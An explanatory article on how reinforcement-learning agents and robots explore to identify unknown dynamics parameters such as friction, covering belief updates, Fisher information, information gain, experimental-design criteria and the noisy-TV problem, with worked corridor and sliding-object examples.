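# How reinforcement-learning agents explore to identify unknown dynamics parameters

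## The problem of a parameter that shows itself only in some places

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards. To act well, the agent needs a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, but it often has only part of one. A delivery robot may have an accurate map of a building but not know how well its wheels grip the floor. Grip is a hidden parameter, a fixed quantity that affects what happens next but that the agent does not observe directly and has to infer from its effects.

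A dynamics parameter may affect an agent's motion only in some situations. As long as a walking robot's feet do not slide, a fairly rough floor and a very rough floor support it in the same way, so its motion cannot be used to tell them apart. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) describes this problem for an estimator that adjusts its friction value until the predicted motion matches the measured motion. The size of each adjustment depends on how much the prediction changes when the friction value changes. Where the prediction does not change, the adjustment can fall to zero, and the robot may collect a lot of movement data without improving its estimate.

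For other parameters, what the agent does matters more than where it is. *PhysVLMM* (2026), a study of how robots can learn the mechanics of doors and drawers, proves that watching a door swing without measuring the force on it rules out no value of its mechanical parameters. This is because a heavy door pushed hard can move the same way as a light door pushed gently. A robot that pulls the door and measures the force it applies gets information, but only about the part it pulled.

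An agent in this position can hope to come across the informative places and actions while it works, or it can seek them out. Seeking them out takes time and sometimes involves risk.

### States, actions and dynamics

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain the basic terms with a racing game. The state is the situation at one moment, which here consists of the track as the driver sees it, the car's speed and the time since the start. An action is what the driver does next, such as steering left or braking. The dynamics are the rule, usually with some randomness, that gives the next state from the current state and action. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, in this game 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. One race is an episode, and the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Because the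 reward for finishing is the same after a slow race as after a fast one, the game also needs a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, so an earlier finish is worth more.

The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process. In the notation of *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the dynamics P and a reward function r. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The return is the total reward over an episode, with or without discounting, and the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

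Hoppmann and Scholz turn their game into a family of games by varying how slippery the track is, as rain would. Each level of slipperiness gives slightly different dynamics, while the states, actions and reward stay the same. The driver still has to know the route and when to brake, but must also find out quickly how slippery this particular track is.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gave this kind of family its standard definition. Their own examples are a player who picks up bats of different weights and lengths, a hand that lifts cups with different amounts of liquid in them, and a driver who moves from one car to another. To the ordinary decision process they add a set Θ of possible parameter values and a probability distribution over that set. The dynamics become

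T(s′ | s, a, θ),

the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s when the parameter has the value θ. At the start of each task chance picks one θ, and that value holds until the next task begins. The length of a bat does not change in the middle of a swing. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the agent can tell when a new task has started. Roboticists still work with this definition: Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, use it for robots that explore in order to estimate physical quantities such as friction.

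The distribution from which chance picks θ also serves as the agent's prior, the probability it gives to each value before it has any data. Each observation then changes those probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the form that *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) applies to unknown dynamics, the probability of a hypothesis after the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it gave to the data. For a single step this reads

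new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × T(s′ | s, a, θ).

The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation. The agent's belief, b, is the current distribution over the hidden parameter.

If T(s′ | s, a, θ) has the same value for every θ, multiplying by it in the belief update scales all the probabilities equally, so the belief does not change. An uninformative region is a set of states and actions where this holds exactly or nearly. In an informative region, the next state depends on the parameter strongly enough to reveal it.

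### An unknown parameter and an unseen state

An agent can be uncertain about what will happen next because it does not know its current state or because it does not know the dynamics. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations of the state, like a driver in thick fog on a familiar dry track who knows how the tyres will hold but cannot see where the car is. In the hidden-parameter problem, the agent is like a driver on a clear morning after rain, who can see exactly where the car is but does not know how the tyres will hold.

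*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) makes the same distinction for a wheeled robot on rough ground. The robot gives the same command twice from what appears to be the same state, and it moves as expected one time but ends up somewhere quite different the other. Its position readings may be accurate, but its model lacks the type of terrain under the wheels, and the outcomes vary too much for ordinary noise to explain.

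An unknown parameter can be treated as a part of the state that the agent never sees, which makes this a hidden-state problem. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that it is still easier than the general case, because θ does not change during the task and, once θ is known, what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, similarly contrast a belief over a hidden state, which can change from step to step, with a belief over dynamics that stay constant for the whole task. Because the dynamics stay constant, a measurement of the car's grip from a minute ago is as good as a fresh one, whereas a reading of its position from a minute ago is almost useless. The agent can therefore learn the parameter first and do the task afterwards.

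This depends on the parameter being constant. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) deals with hidden factors that evolve during the task, such as the wind on a walking robot, so old data lose their value. The two kinds of ignorance can also occur together. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (Zhang and Ornik, 2026) considers a robot with unknown dynamics that must sometimes cross regions where it gets no measurement of its own state. The robot cannot identify the local dynamics inside such a region, because identification requires comparing commands with the resulting motion. It has to choose a working model before it enters and carry out a prepared sequence of commands.

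### A corridor with a test strip

For example, suppose a robot stands at cell 0 of a corridor, and a test strip lies at cell 10. In each cell the robot can step left, step right or push against the floor. The state is the robot's cell number and the result of its last push, and the robot sees both. The hidden parameter is grip, which is either good or poor, with a prior of 50/50. A push on the strip succeeds with probability 0.9 if grip is good and 0.1 if grip is poor. Grip has no effect anywhere else in the corridor.

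Afterwards the robot picks one of two routes to its destination. The short route is worth 10 if grip is good and 0 if it is poor. The long route is worth 6 either way. If the robot assigns probability b to good grip, the short route is worth 10b on average, so the robot should take it only when b is above 0.6.

This set-up makes the task easier because the robot already knows where the strip is, how often a push succeeds in each case, and that grip is the only unknown. Murillo-González and Liu object that this last assumption is strong for a robot outdoors, since nobody can list in advance every property of the ground that might matter. The corridor example uses it to keep the arithmetic short.

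Suppose the robot has reached the strip and its first push succeeds. Good grip gave this result a probability of 0.9 and poor grip gave it 0.1, so the new belief in good grip is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If a second push also succeeds, the same calculation starts from 0.9 and gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. Each success multiplies the odds of good grip by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. One success and one failure therefore cancel, returning the robot's estimate to its starting value.

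| Results on the strip | Chance of these results | Belief that grip is good | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push yet | – | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| One success | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| One failure | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Two successes | 0.41 | 0.988 | 0.10 |
| One success, one failure | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Two failures | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the entropy of the belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers it equals −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b), which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of an observation is the expected drop in entropy. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity under the name mutual information. The first push lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits whichever way it turns out, so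 it yields 0.53 bits. A second push yields a further 0.21 bits on average, less than half as much, because the first has already removed about half of the uncertainty.

A step anywhere else gives no information about the grip. Suppose that a step at cell 4 fails one time in five because of a loose tile. The failure may be surprising, but its probability is 0.2 whether the grip is good or poor, so the belief afterwards is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5, the same as before. A thousand steps between cells 0 and 9 would leave the robot as uncertain as at the start.

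The robot needs only its current state and belief to decide what to do next, so the literature makes the belief part of the state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting problem as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose "hyper-states" pair an ordinary state with a belief about the unknown dynamics. In the corridor, walking changes only the robot's cell, while a first push on the strip changes only its belief, from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability.

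### Random exploration, passive learning and directed exploration

Many early learning controllers explored by choosing some of their actions at random, without regard to what those actions would reveal. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, warned that this could be a poor method when bad experiences can do harm, and proposed sending the agent into unknown regions in a more directed way. Amin and colleagues trace the division between undirected and directed methods to a 1992 paper by Thrun, and give the random walk as the simplest undirected method. In the corridor, a robot that explores at random wanders back and forth near its starting point, usually needs far more than ten steps to reach the strip, and must then happen to push while it is there.

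In passive learning, the agent doesn't explore, even randomly. It pursues its task and learns from whatever data that happens to produce. Most ordinary control works this way. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) criticises conventional vehicle controllers because they take no action to reduce their uncertainty as long as they meet their targets. The passive robot in the corridor compares 5 for the short route with 6 for the long one, takes the long route and never touches the strip. Given a belief of 0.5, this choice is correct. But if the robot made the same trip every day over the same floor, it would always take the long route, even if the grip were excellent, because its belief would keep it off the short route, where it could collect evidence that might change that belief.

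Directed exploration means choosing actions because the agent expects them to reveal the hidden parameter. The directed robot walks straight to cell 10, pushes, and picks its route based on its updated belief. Amin and colleagues use "directed" more broadly, to include agents that seek out states they have seldom visited. Such an agent would also reach the strip, but only because the strip was new to it, and it would be just as interested in cell 9. Palafox and colleagues stress that a robot has to steer itself through the states that yield informative observations, whereas a statistician designing an experiment can often choose directly what to observe. The robot in the corridor must take ten steps that reveal nothing before one push that reveals a good deal, so a robot that looked only one step ahead for information would have no reason to leave cell 0.

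The robot in the corridor knows where the strip is, but in other problems an agent has to work out for itself which states and actions are informative. If it does not, chance determines whether and how soon it reaches them. If it does, it must still plan a course of action whose later steps depend on observations it has not yet made. Zhang and Ornik describe a trade-off for a robot on its way to a target, where visiting a more informative region may add travel time, while the direct route may offer fewer chances to learn. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises expected future returns. If the long route in the corridor were worth 11 instead of 6, a push on the strip would still yield 0.53 bits of information, but the robot would have no use for it.

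## What makes a region informative

A robot can often use its model of the dynamics to work out where to test an unknown parameter. For a given state and action, it predicts the next state under two slightly different values of the parameter. If the predictions differ, trying that action in that state will help the robot tell the values apart; otherwise, it will learn nothing about the parameter. The sensitivity is the change in the prediction per unit of change in the parameter.

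Take an object sliding across a floor. Suppose the floor is perfectly slippery apart from one rough patch, and the robot wants to know the patch's friction coefficient μ, a number that determines how quickly the patch slows a moving object. Gravity, g, is 9.8 m/s², and the robot reads the object's speed v every dt = 0.1 seconds. While the object slides on the patch,

next v = v − μ × g × dt + noise = v − 0.98μ + noise.

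The noise comes from small random jolts and has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. On the patch, raising μ by 0.1 lowers the predicted next speed by 0.098 m/s, so the sensitivity is −0.98, however fast the object is moving. On the slippery floor, μ does not appear in the equation and the sensitivity is zero. It is also zero for an object that lies still on the patch with nothing pushing it, because the object will stay there whatever μ is. The informative region therefore consists of the states in which the object is moving on the patch.

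For some parameters, speed matters too. Air resistance reduces an object's speed by about k × v² × dt per step, where k is an unknown drag coefficient, so the sensitivity of the next speed to k is −v² × dt. With a step of 0.1 s, that is −0.1 at 1 m/s and −1.6 at 4 m/s. A robot estimating k should therefore throw the object fast, and it can do so anywhere.

When the dynamics exist only as simulator code, the robot can estimate the sensitivity by running the simulator twice. Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE*, raise and lower each parameter slightly, then divide the change in the prediction by the difference between the two parameter values. For an object on the patch at 2 m/s, a noise-free simulator returns 1.6962 m/s with μ = 0.31 and 1.7158 m/s with μ = 0.29. The difference, −0.0196, divided by 0.02 gives −0.98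 again.

### Fisher information and the limit on precision

A sensitivity of 0.98 is worth a great deal if the speed fluctuates by 0.01 m/s and almost nothing if it fluctuates by 10 m/s. Fisher information takes both into account. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the data as the parameter changes. Suppose the next state s′ equals a prediction f(s, a, θ) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

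log p(s′ | s, a, θ) = −(s′ − f(s, a, θ))² / (2σ²) + constant,

and its slope with respect to θ is

(s′ − f(s, a, θ)) / σ² × ∂f/∂θ.

The average of (s′ − f)² is σ², because that is what the noise variance means. Squaring the slope and averaging therefore leaves

Fisher information of one step = (∂f/∂θ)² / σ².

The information from each step adds up over a trajectory. Yu and colleagues show that the policy's action probabilities do not depend on the hidden parameter, so they drop out of the slope and only the transitions remain. The noise in different steps is independent, so the products of different steps' slopes average to zero. The total is therefore the sum of the squared gradients along the trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces and divided by the noise variance. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) use this form in *ASID* to plan how a robot arm should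 explore. The policy still matters because it determines which states the robot reaches, and so which gradients go into the sum.

In the sliding example, each moving step on the patch gives 0.98² / 0.1² ≈ 96. A step off the patch, or at rest, gives 0. Doubling the noise would reduce the 96 to 24.

Under the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, is at least 1 divided by the total Fisher information. After 25 moving steps on the patch the total is 2,401, so the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate of μ is at least 1/√2,401 = 1/49, or about 0.0204, however the robot processes its data. Another thousand steps on the slippery floor would not lower this limit.

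Simple averaging reaches the limit here. Each step gives its own estimate of μ, the loss of speed divided by 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.102. Averaging 25 of these estimates divides the standard deviation by five, and halving it from there takes 100 steps in total. When f is not linear in the parameter, the limit can be harder to reach. Memmel and colleagues note that the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, attains it only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

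A robot with a good prior can have a smaller error than the bound when it has little data, because the bound applies to unbiased estimates and a Bayesian estimate is biased towards the prior. If the robot starts with a standard deviation of 0.2 for μ, one step reduces it to 0.091, which is below the one-step bound of 0.102. By 25 steps the difference has almost disappeared.

Fisher information is a limited guide to exploration because it describes only small changes around one value of the parameter. Suppose the object lies still on the patch, and the robot pushes it for one step with a force of 0.4 times its weight. If the same μ governs starting and sliding, the object moves only when μ is below 0.4. At a guess of 0.6, a slightly different μ would not change the prediction, so the Fisher information is zero. But if the robot thinks 0.2 is equally likely, the push is a good test, because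 with μ = 0.2 the object would reach about 0.2 m/s, which is two standard deviations of the noise.

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in their survey *Optimal experimental design* that experiments on nonlinear models are hard to plan because the Fisher information depends on the unknown parameter. Experimenters can use a single best guess of the parameter, which is simple, but the resulting plan may depend heavily on that guess. They can instead average over the prior or plan for the worst case.

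### Information gain

Information gain, the expected drop in the belief's entropy, avoids the single guess because it uses the whole belief. With H for entropy,

information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | s′).

Huan and colleagues credit Dennis Lindley with proposing expected information gain in 1956 as a criterion for choosing experiments. They also give an equivalent form, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, which measures how far an observation moves the belief. A single observation can leave the robot less certain than before. In the corridor, a failure after a success raises the robot's uncertainty from 0.47 bits back to 1. The average gain is never negative, however, and it is zero only if the observation and the parameter are statistically independent, which gives an exact test for an uninformative region. The test also works for the corridor's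 two grip values, for which there is no gradient to take.

The gain can also be calculated from the other side, as the entropy of the next state minus the entropy it would still have if the robot knew the parameter. This is the easiest route for the sliding object. The entropy of a normally distributed quantity is ½ ln(2πe × variance). Suppose the belief about μ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot's uncertainty about μ then contributes 0.98² × 0.2² = 0.0384 to the variance of the next speed, and the noise contributes 0.01, which makes 0.0484 in total. If the robot knew μ, only the 0.01 would remain. So

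information gain = ½ ln(0.0484 / 0.01) = 0.79 nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. For several state variables and parameters the same calculation gives

½ ln(det S / det P), with S = F Σ Fᵀ + P,

where F is the matrix of sensitivities, Σ the covariance of the belief, P the covariance of the noise, and det the determinant, which measures the volume of a cloud of uncertainty. S describes the spread of the next state as the robot now predicts it, and P the part of that spread that no knowledge of the parameter would remove.

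With one parameter, the information gain equals ½ ln(1 + prior variance × Fisher information). Fisher information describes how informative a region's observations are, while information gain also depends on how much the robot already knows. The first step on the patch yields 0.79 nats and the twenty-sixth yields 0.02, although the Fisher information of both is 96. Palafox and colleagues connect the two measures in the same way, using the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a normally distributed belief. Each update adds the observation's Fisher information to the inverse of the belief's covariance. In the example, the first step raises the inverse variance from 25 to 121, which gives the standard deviation of 0.091.

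A robot usually has to plan many steps at once, so the order of events matters. Each future belief depends on the observations before it but cannot affect them. Ordinary mutual information between the sequences of beliefs and observations ignores this order, so Palafox and colleagues start from directed information, a quantity due to James Massey that respects it. Directed information is a sum over steps. Each term is the entropy of the next observation given the past observations and actions, minus the entropy that would remain if the agent also knew the parameter value. This works for any kind of model and any way of updating beliefs, as long as the dynamics are Markov and the noise is additive.

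Their Theorem 1 gives four conditions under which directed information reduces to ½ ln(det S / det P), summed over the planned steps. The agent must observe the state directly, its belief must be a normal distribution, the dynamics must be approximately linear in the parameter around the current estimate, and the belief must stay fixed for the whole plan.

The last assumption makes the simple formula overcount information. Over 25 steps on the patch, the formula gives 25 × 0.79 = 19.7 nats, but the data contain only ½ ln(1 + 0.04 × 2,401) = 2.29 nats, because much of the information from each step repeats what the robot learned earlier. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) uses a sum of the same form, with the model's uncertainty from before the episode, and proves that it is an upper limit on the information gained. A planner that uses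 the sum may therefore keep the robot on the patch long after it has learned what it needs. Palafox and colleagues reduce the problem by replanning after every observation, which limits the overcounting to a single plan.

### Choosing between informative regions

With several unknown parameters, Fisher information is a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter. To choose the most informative plan, a robot must first reduce this matrix to one number. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to very different plans.

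Suppose the floor has three rough patches, A, B and C, each with its own unknown friction, and the robot has time for 30 moving steps. It could spend ten on each patch, or 28 on A and one on each of the others. The information matrix is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the information about one patch's friction. Eigenvalues generally measure the information about particular combinations of parameters, but here they are just the three diagonal entries.

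| Steps on A / B / C | Lowest possible standard deviation for A, B, C | Trace of the inverse | Determinant (even split = 1) | Smallest eigenvalue | Plain trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.032, 0.032, 0.032 | 0.0031 | 1 | 960 | 2,881 |
| 28 / 1 / 1 | 0.019, 0.102, 0.102 | 0.0212 | 0.028 | 96 | 2,881 |
| 30 / 0 / 0 | 0.019, no limit, no limit | infinite | 0 | 0 | 2,881 |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A-optimality minimises the trace of the inverse of the information matrix, which is the sum of the lowest possible variances of the parameter estimates. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region in which the parameters probably lie. E-optimality maximises its smallest eigenvalue, which improves the estimate of the combination of parameters that the data determine least precisely. All three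 criteria rank the even split first. The trace of the information matrix itself adds up information regardless of which parameter it concerns, so it gives the even split the same score as a plan that never visits B or C.

Maximising the plain trace is not equivalent to A-optimality, as Huan and colleagues point out, and Laky and colleagues complain that researchers have long mistaken it for A-optimality. The plain trace requires no matrix inverse, so it still works when the data contain almost no information about some parameter and the other criteria become numerically unstable. Huan and colleagues also cite work that interprets the plain trace, averaged over the prior, in terms of information. Yu and colleagues take the plain trace as their ideal objective. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*,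 minimise the trace of the inverse, as do Memmel and colleagues. In Memmel and colleagues' work, a simulated arm hit a ball across three surfaces with different friction, covering them about evenly.

Summing information gains with the belief held fixed has the same defect as the plain trace. If the robot starts with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each patch, each of the 30 steps counts for 0.79 nats wherever it takes place, so the 10/10/10 and 28/1/1 plans both total 23.7 nats. The true joint gain is 5.5 nats for the first plan and 3.9 for the second.

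The even split is so clearly best only because the three patches are equally easy to measure. If patch C is bumpy and the noise there is 0.3 m/s instead of 0.1, a step on C gives about 10.7 units of information instead of 96, and the best split depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Best split of 30 steps | Lowest possible standard deviation for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant (D) | 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.032, 0.032, 0.097 |
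| Trace of the inverse (A) | 6 / 6 / 18 | 0.042, 0.042, 0.072 |
| Smallest eigenvalue (E) | 3 / 3 / 24 | 0.059, 0.059, 0.062 |
| Plain trace | any split with nothing on C | no limit for C |

The determinant is a product, so doubling the information about A counts as much as doubling the information about C, even though A is already well known. The resulting plan leaves C three times as uncertain as the others. Laky and colleagues recommend the determinant for learning broadly when uneven results are acceptable, the trace of the inverse for improving poorly known parameters, and the smallest eigenvalue for improving the worst-known combination of parameters. They also describe a criterion that depends only on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A plan that provides very little information about any parameter can score well on it, so they advise using it alongside another criterion.

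The trace of the inverse also depends on the choice of units. Changing an unknown mass from kilograms to grams multiplies its variance by a million, which may make the trace depend almost entirely on the mass. Huan and colleagues note that the determinant does not have this problem, since a change of units multiplies it by the same factor for every plan and does not change their ranking. Yu and colleagues keep to physically meaningful parameters partly to avoid distortions from arbitrary scales.

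A designer therefore has to decide which errors matter before choosing a formula. If the robot will later push objects across all three patches and a bad estimate of any of them would spoil the task, the trace of the inverse or the smallest eigenvalue is the safer choice. If its route crosses only patch A, the 30/0/0 plan is best. Huan and colleagues describe versions of the criteria that count only selected parameters or combinations of them. Including the prior also helps, because it makes the trace of the inverse finite even for a plan that skips a patch. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the 30/0/0 plan scores 0.080, which is poor but can be compared with the scores of other plans.

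### Information, surprise and novelty

Sending a robot where its predictions fail helps it learn only if the failures come from ignorance. Suppose that cell 3 of the corridor contains a device that flips a coin whenever the robot pushes there, and that the coin is fair whether the grip is good or poor. Before its first push anywhere, the robot gives even odds to the two results on the coin cell and to success and failure on the test strip. The two outcomes are equally unpredictable, with an entropy of 1 bit each.

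The difference shows when the entropy is split into two parts, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

entropy of the observation = entropy that remains once the unknown is known + information gain.

The outcome of a push on the strip has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the grip would remove 0.53 bits, which is the information gain, and leave 0.47. The coin cell also has 1 bit, but knowing the grip would remove none of it, so the gain is zero. Researchers call uncertainty that more data cannot remove aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Once the robot has pushed on the strip often enough to be sure of the grip, the strip's entropy drops to 0.47 bits while the coin cell's stays at 1. A robot that goes wherever it is most uncertain about the outcome would then keep flipping the coin indefinitely.

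In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures of surprise. Shannon surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened, so it is large for any improbable event. In their example, a dart is equally likely to hit any spot on a board, so every throw has a high Shannon surprise, but nobody learns anything from it. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs after the event from its beliefs before it, and its average over possible outcomes is the information gain. If the robot in the corridor sees one success on the strip and then one failure, the failure has a Shannon surprise of 2.5 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits. Either result of the coin flip has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit and a Bayesian surprise of 0.

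Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise shrinks as evidence accumulates, so an agent with a long history may hardly react to a rare and important event. This is appropriate for a fixed parameter, because one odd result should not outweigh a thousand ordinary ones. But if the floor can change, it is a fault, because the robot would be slow to notice that the strip had become icy.

*Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, distinguishes surprise, which measures how unexpected a transition is under the agent's model, from novelty, which measures how rarely the agent has encountered a state, regardless of what the model predicted.

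Reinforcement-learning agents can be drawn to pure noise, a well-known problem called the noisy-TV problem after an agent that stops exploring to stare at static on a screen. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain that this happens when agents earn a bonus for prediction errors or unfamiliar observations, because static never stops producing both. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much this can harm learning, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells that each showed a picture of 200 pixels. In half of the grid the pictures were fixed and a model could learn them. In the other half every visit produced 200 new coin flips, so the error there could not fall below about 7.07 however long the model trained. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error, an idea Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, had an average error of 7.1 on the learnable half, as bad as on pure noise. The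 error was 2.9 for an agent rewarded for improving its predictions, a rule Schmidhuber proposed later in 1991.

Rewarding an agent for improving its model comes close to rewarding it for gaining information. Hou and colleagues give their agent a bonus equal to the fall in its model's expected error since the last update. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise and the model, this bonus is zero exactly when the information gain about the model's parameters is zero. The agent does not need to know in advance which parts of its environment are random, but it must visit a region enough times to tell whether its predictions are improving.

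People can be drawn to noise as well. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants searched for money in a network of 61 images, 50 of which formed a region where most choices led to another image at random. Participants who had found only the smallest prize kept searching the random region for about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. Simulated agents that sought information gain stopped favoring the region once there was nothing more to learn about how it worked. A model that sought novelty reproduced the main patterns in people's behavior.

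Information gain protects an agent from noise only if it measures what the agent learns about a fixed parameter rather than a passing state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. If the agent treats the face that comes up as the unknown, each throw removes ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of uncertainty, so the agent can keep gaining information forever, even though the face doesn't help it predict later throws. If the unknown is instead a fixed parameter, such as how the die is weighted, the gain from each further throw shrinks towards zero, and an agent that already knows the die is fair gains nothing from throwing it.

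## When random exploration finds the informative region

An agent that cannot plan a route to the informative region may still reach it by acting at random. Depending on the dynamics, this may take slightly longer than going there directly, or so long that the agent never learns the parameter.

Suppose the robot in the corridor steps left or right with equal probability, except at cell 0, where a wall forces it to move to cell 1. From any other cell x, its squared position becomes (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average x² + 1. Its squared position therefore grows by 1 per step on average, including at cell 0. The strip is at cell 10, where the squared position is 100, so the robot takes 100 steps on average to reach it, compared with 10 if it walks straight there. It arrives within 20 steps only 5.3% of the time, and 37% of the time it has not arrived after 100 steps. If the strip were at cell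 20, the average would be 400 steps.

The robot must also push when it reaches the strip. Suppose it chooses left, right and push with equal probability, and the corridor ends at the strip. It now wastes a third of its actions pushing on ordinary floor, which raises the average time to reach the strip to 150 actions. Once there, it is twice as likely to walk away as to push. On average, it first pushes on the strip at its 210th action, while the directed robot does so at its 11th.

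Random exploration is much slower when something keeps drawing the robot back. If its ordinary work is near cell 0, it may choose left twice as often as right. It then needs 4,062 steps on average to reach cell 10 and about 4.2 million to reach cell 20, because each extra cell roughly doubles the time.

### A threshold that random inputs rarely cross

Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, give an example in which the dynamics themselves pull the agent back. The state x and the input u are both vectors of d numbers, and the input can have a length of at most 1. The state starts at zero and there is no noise. As long as the length of x is at most 3/2,

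next x = ½x + u.

Beyond 3/2, an unknown matrix A₂ takes the place of the ½. The agent can learn about A₂ only from states longer than 3/2.

An agent can easily reach the informative region by repeating an input. If it applies the same input of length 1 three times, the state has length 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the next transition depends on A₂.

An agent that draws each input independently, with length 1 and a random direction, has much more trouble reaching the informative region. Its state is the latest input plus half the one before, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. Independent random directions cancel on average, so the state's mean squared length is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 4/3, compared with 9/4 at the threshold.

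To cross the threshold, the agent needs several inputs that happen to point roughly the same way. One step changes the state's squared length from r² to r²/4 + 1 + rc, where c is the cosine of the angle between the state and the new input. Even from a length of 3/2, the longest possible before crossing, c must be above 0.458, so the angle must be less than 63 degrees. When the number of dimensions d is large, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and by a standard bound the probability of such a small angle is at most e^(−0.105d).

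With d = 1, the only inputs are +1 and −1. The agent crosses once it draws the same input three times in a row, which takes 7 steps on average. With d = 100, the bound implies an average of more than 36,000 steps, and with d = 200, more than a billion.

The problem here is that the inputs are independent of one another. An agent that drew one direction at random and held it for three steps would cross every time, for any d. To learn all of A₂, it would need to do this in at least d different directions, which is still manageable. Mania and colleagues go further by planning trajectories towards poorly known features, which is a form of directed exploration.

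### Why random inputs suffice in linear systems

In a linear system,

next x = Ax + Bu + noise,

the sensitivity of the next state to an entry of A is a component of the state, and its sensitivity to an entry of B is a component of the input. There is no threshold to cross. Any movement in a given direction provides information about the parameters that act on that direction, in proportion to the square of the movement.

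Control engineers have a condition for data that are rich enough, called persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of features, the known quantities that the unknown parameters multiply. In a linear system φ is the state and the input stacked together. The data are persistently exciting if there is a number s > 0 and a window length m such that, in every window of m steps,

(1/m) × sum of φφᵀ ⪰ s² I.

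Persistent excitation means that the average squared size of the features φ is at least s² in every direction. If the noise has variance σ², the Fisher information matrix is the sum of φφᵀ divided by σ². Its smallest eigenvalue, which E-optimality maximises, therefore grows by at least s²/σ² per step on average. The error in the least accurately known combination of parameters then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

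A controller that doesn't explore can fail this condition even in a linear system. Suppose a robot has a single state x, with next x = ax + bu, and its controller always applies u = −0.5x. Every observed transition then follows next x = (a − 0.5b)x. The values a = 1 and b = 1 give the same motion as a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish them. If the controller adds a small random number η to each input, the next state shifts by bη, which reveals b.

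Independent random inputs are generally enough to identify the parameters. Least squares picks the parameters with the smallest total squared prediction error. In *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2024) credit Simchowitz and co-authors (2018) with proving that, under suitable conditions, such inputs let least squares converge at the best possible rate.

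In *Naive exploration is optimal for online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved a stronger result for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard problem of controlling a linear system whose cost is a quadratic function of state and input. They showed that no method can make regret, the loss compared with a controller that knew the dynamics from the start, grow more slowly than √T. A controller that acts as if its current estimate were correct and adds random noise to its inputs achieves that rate.

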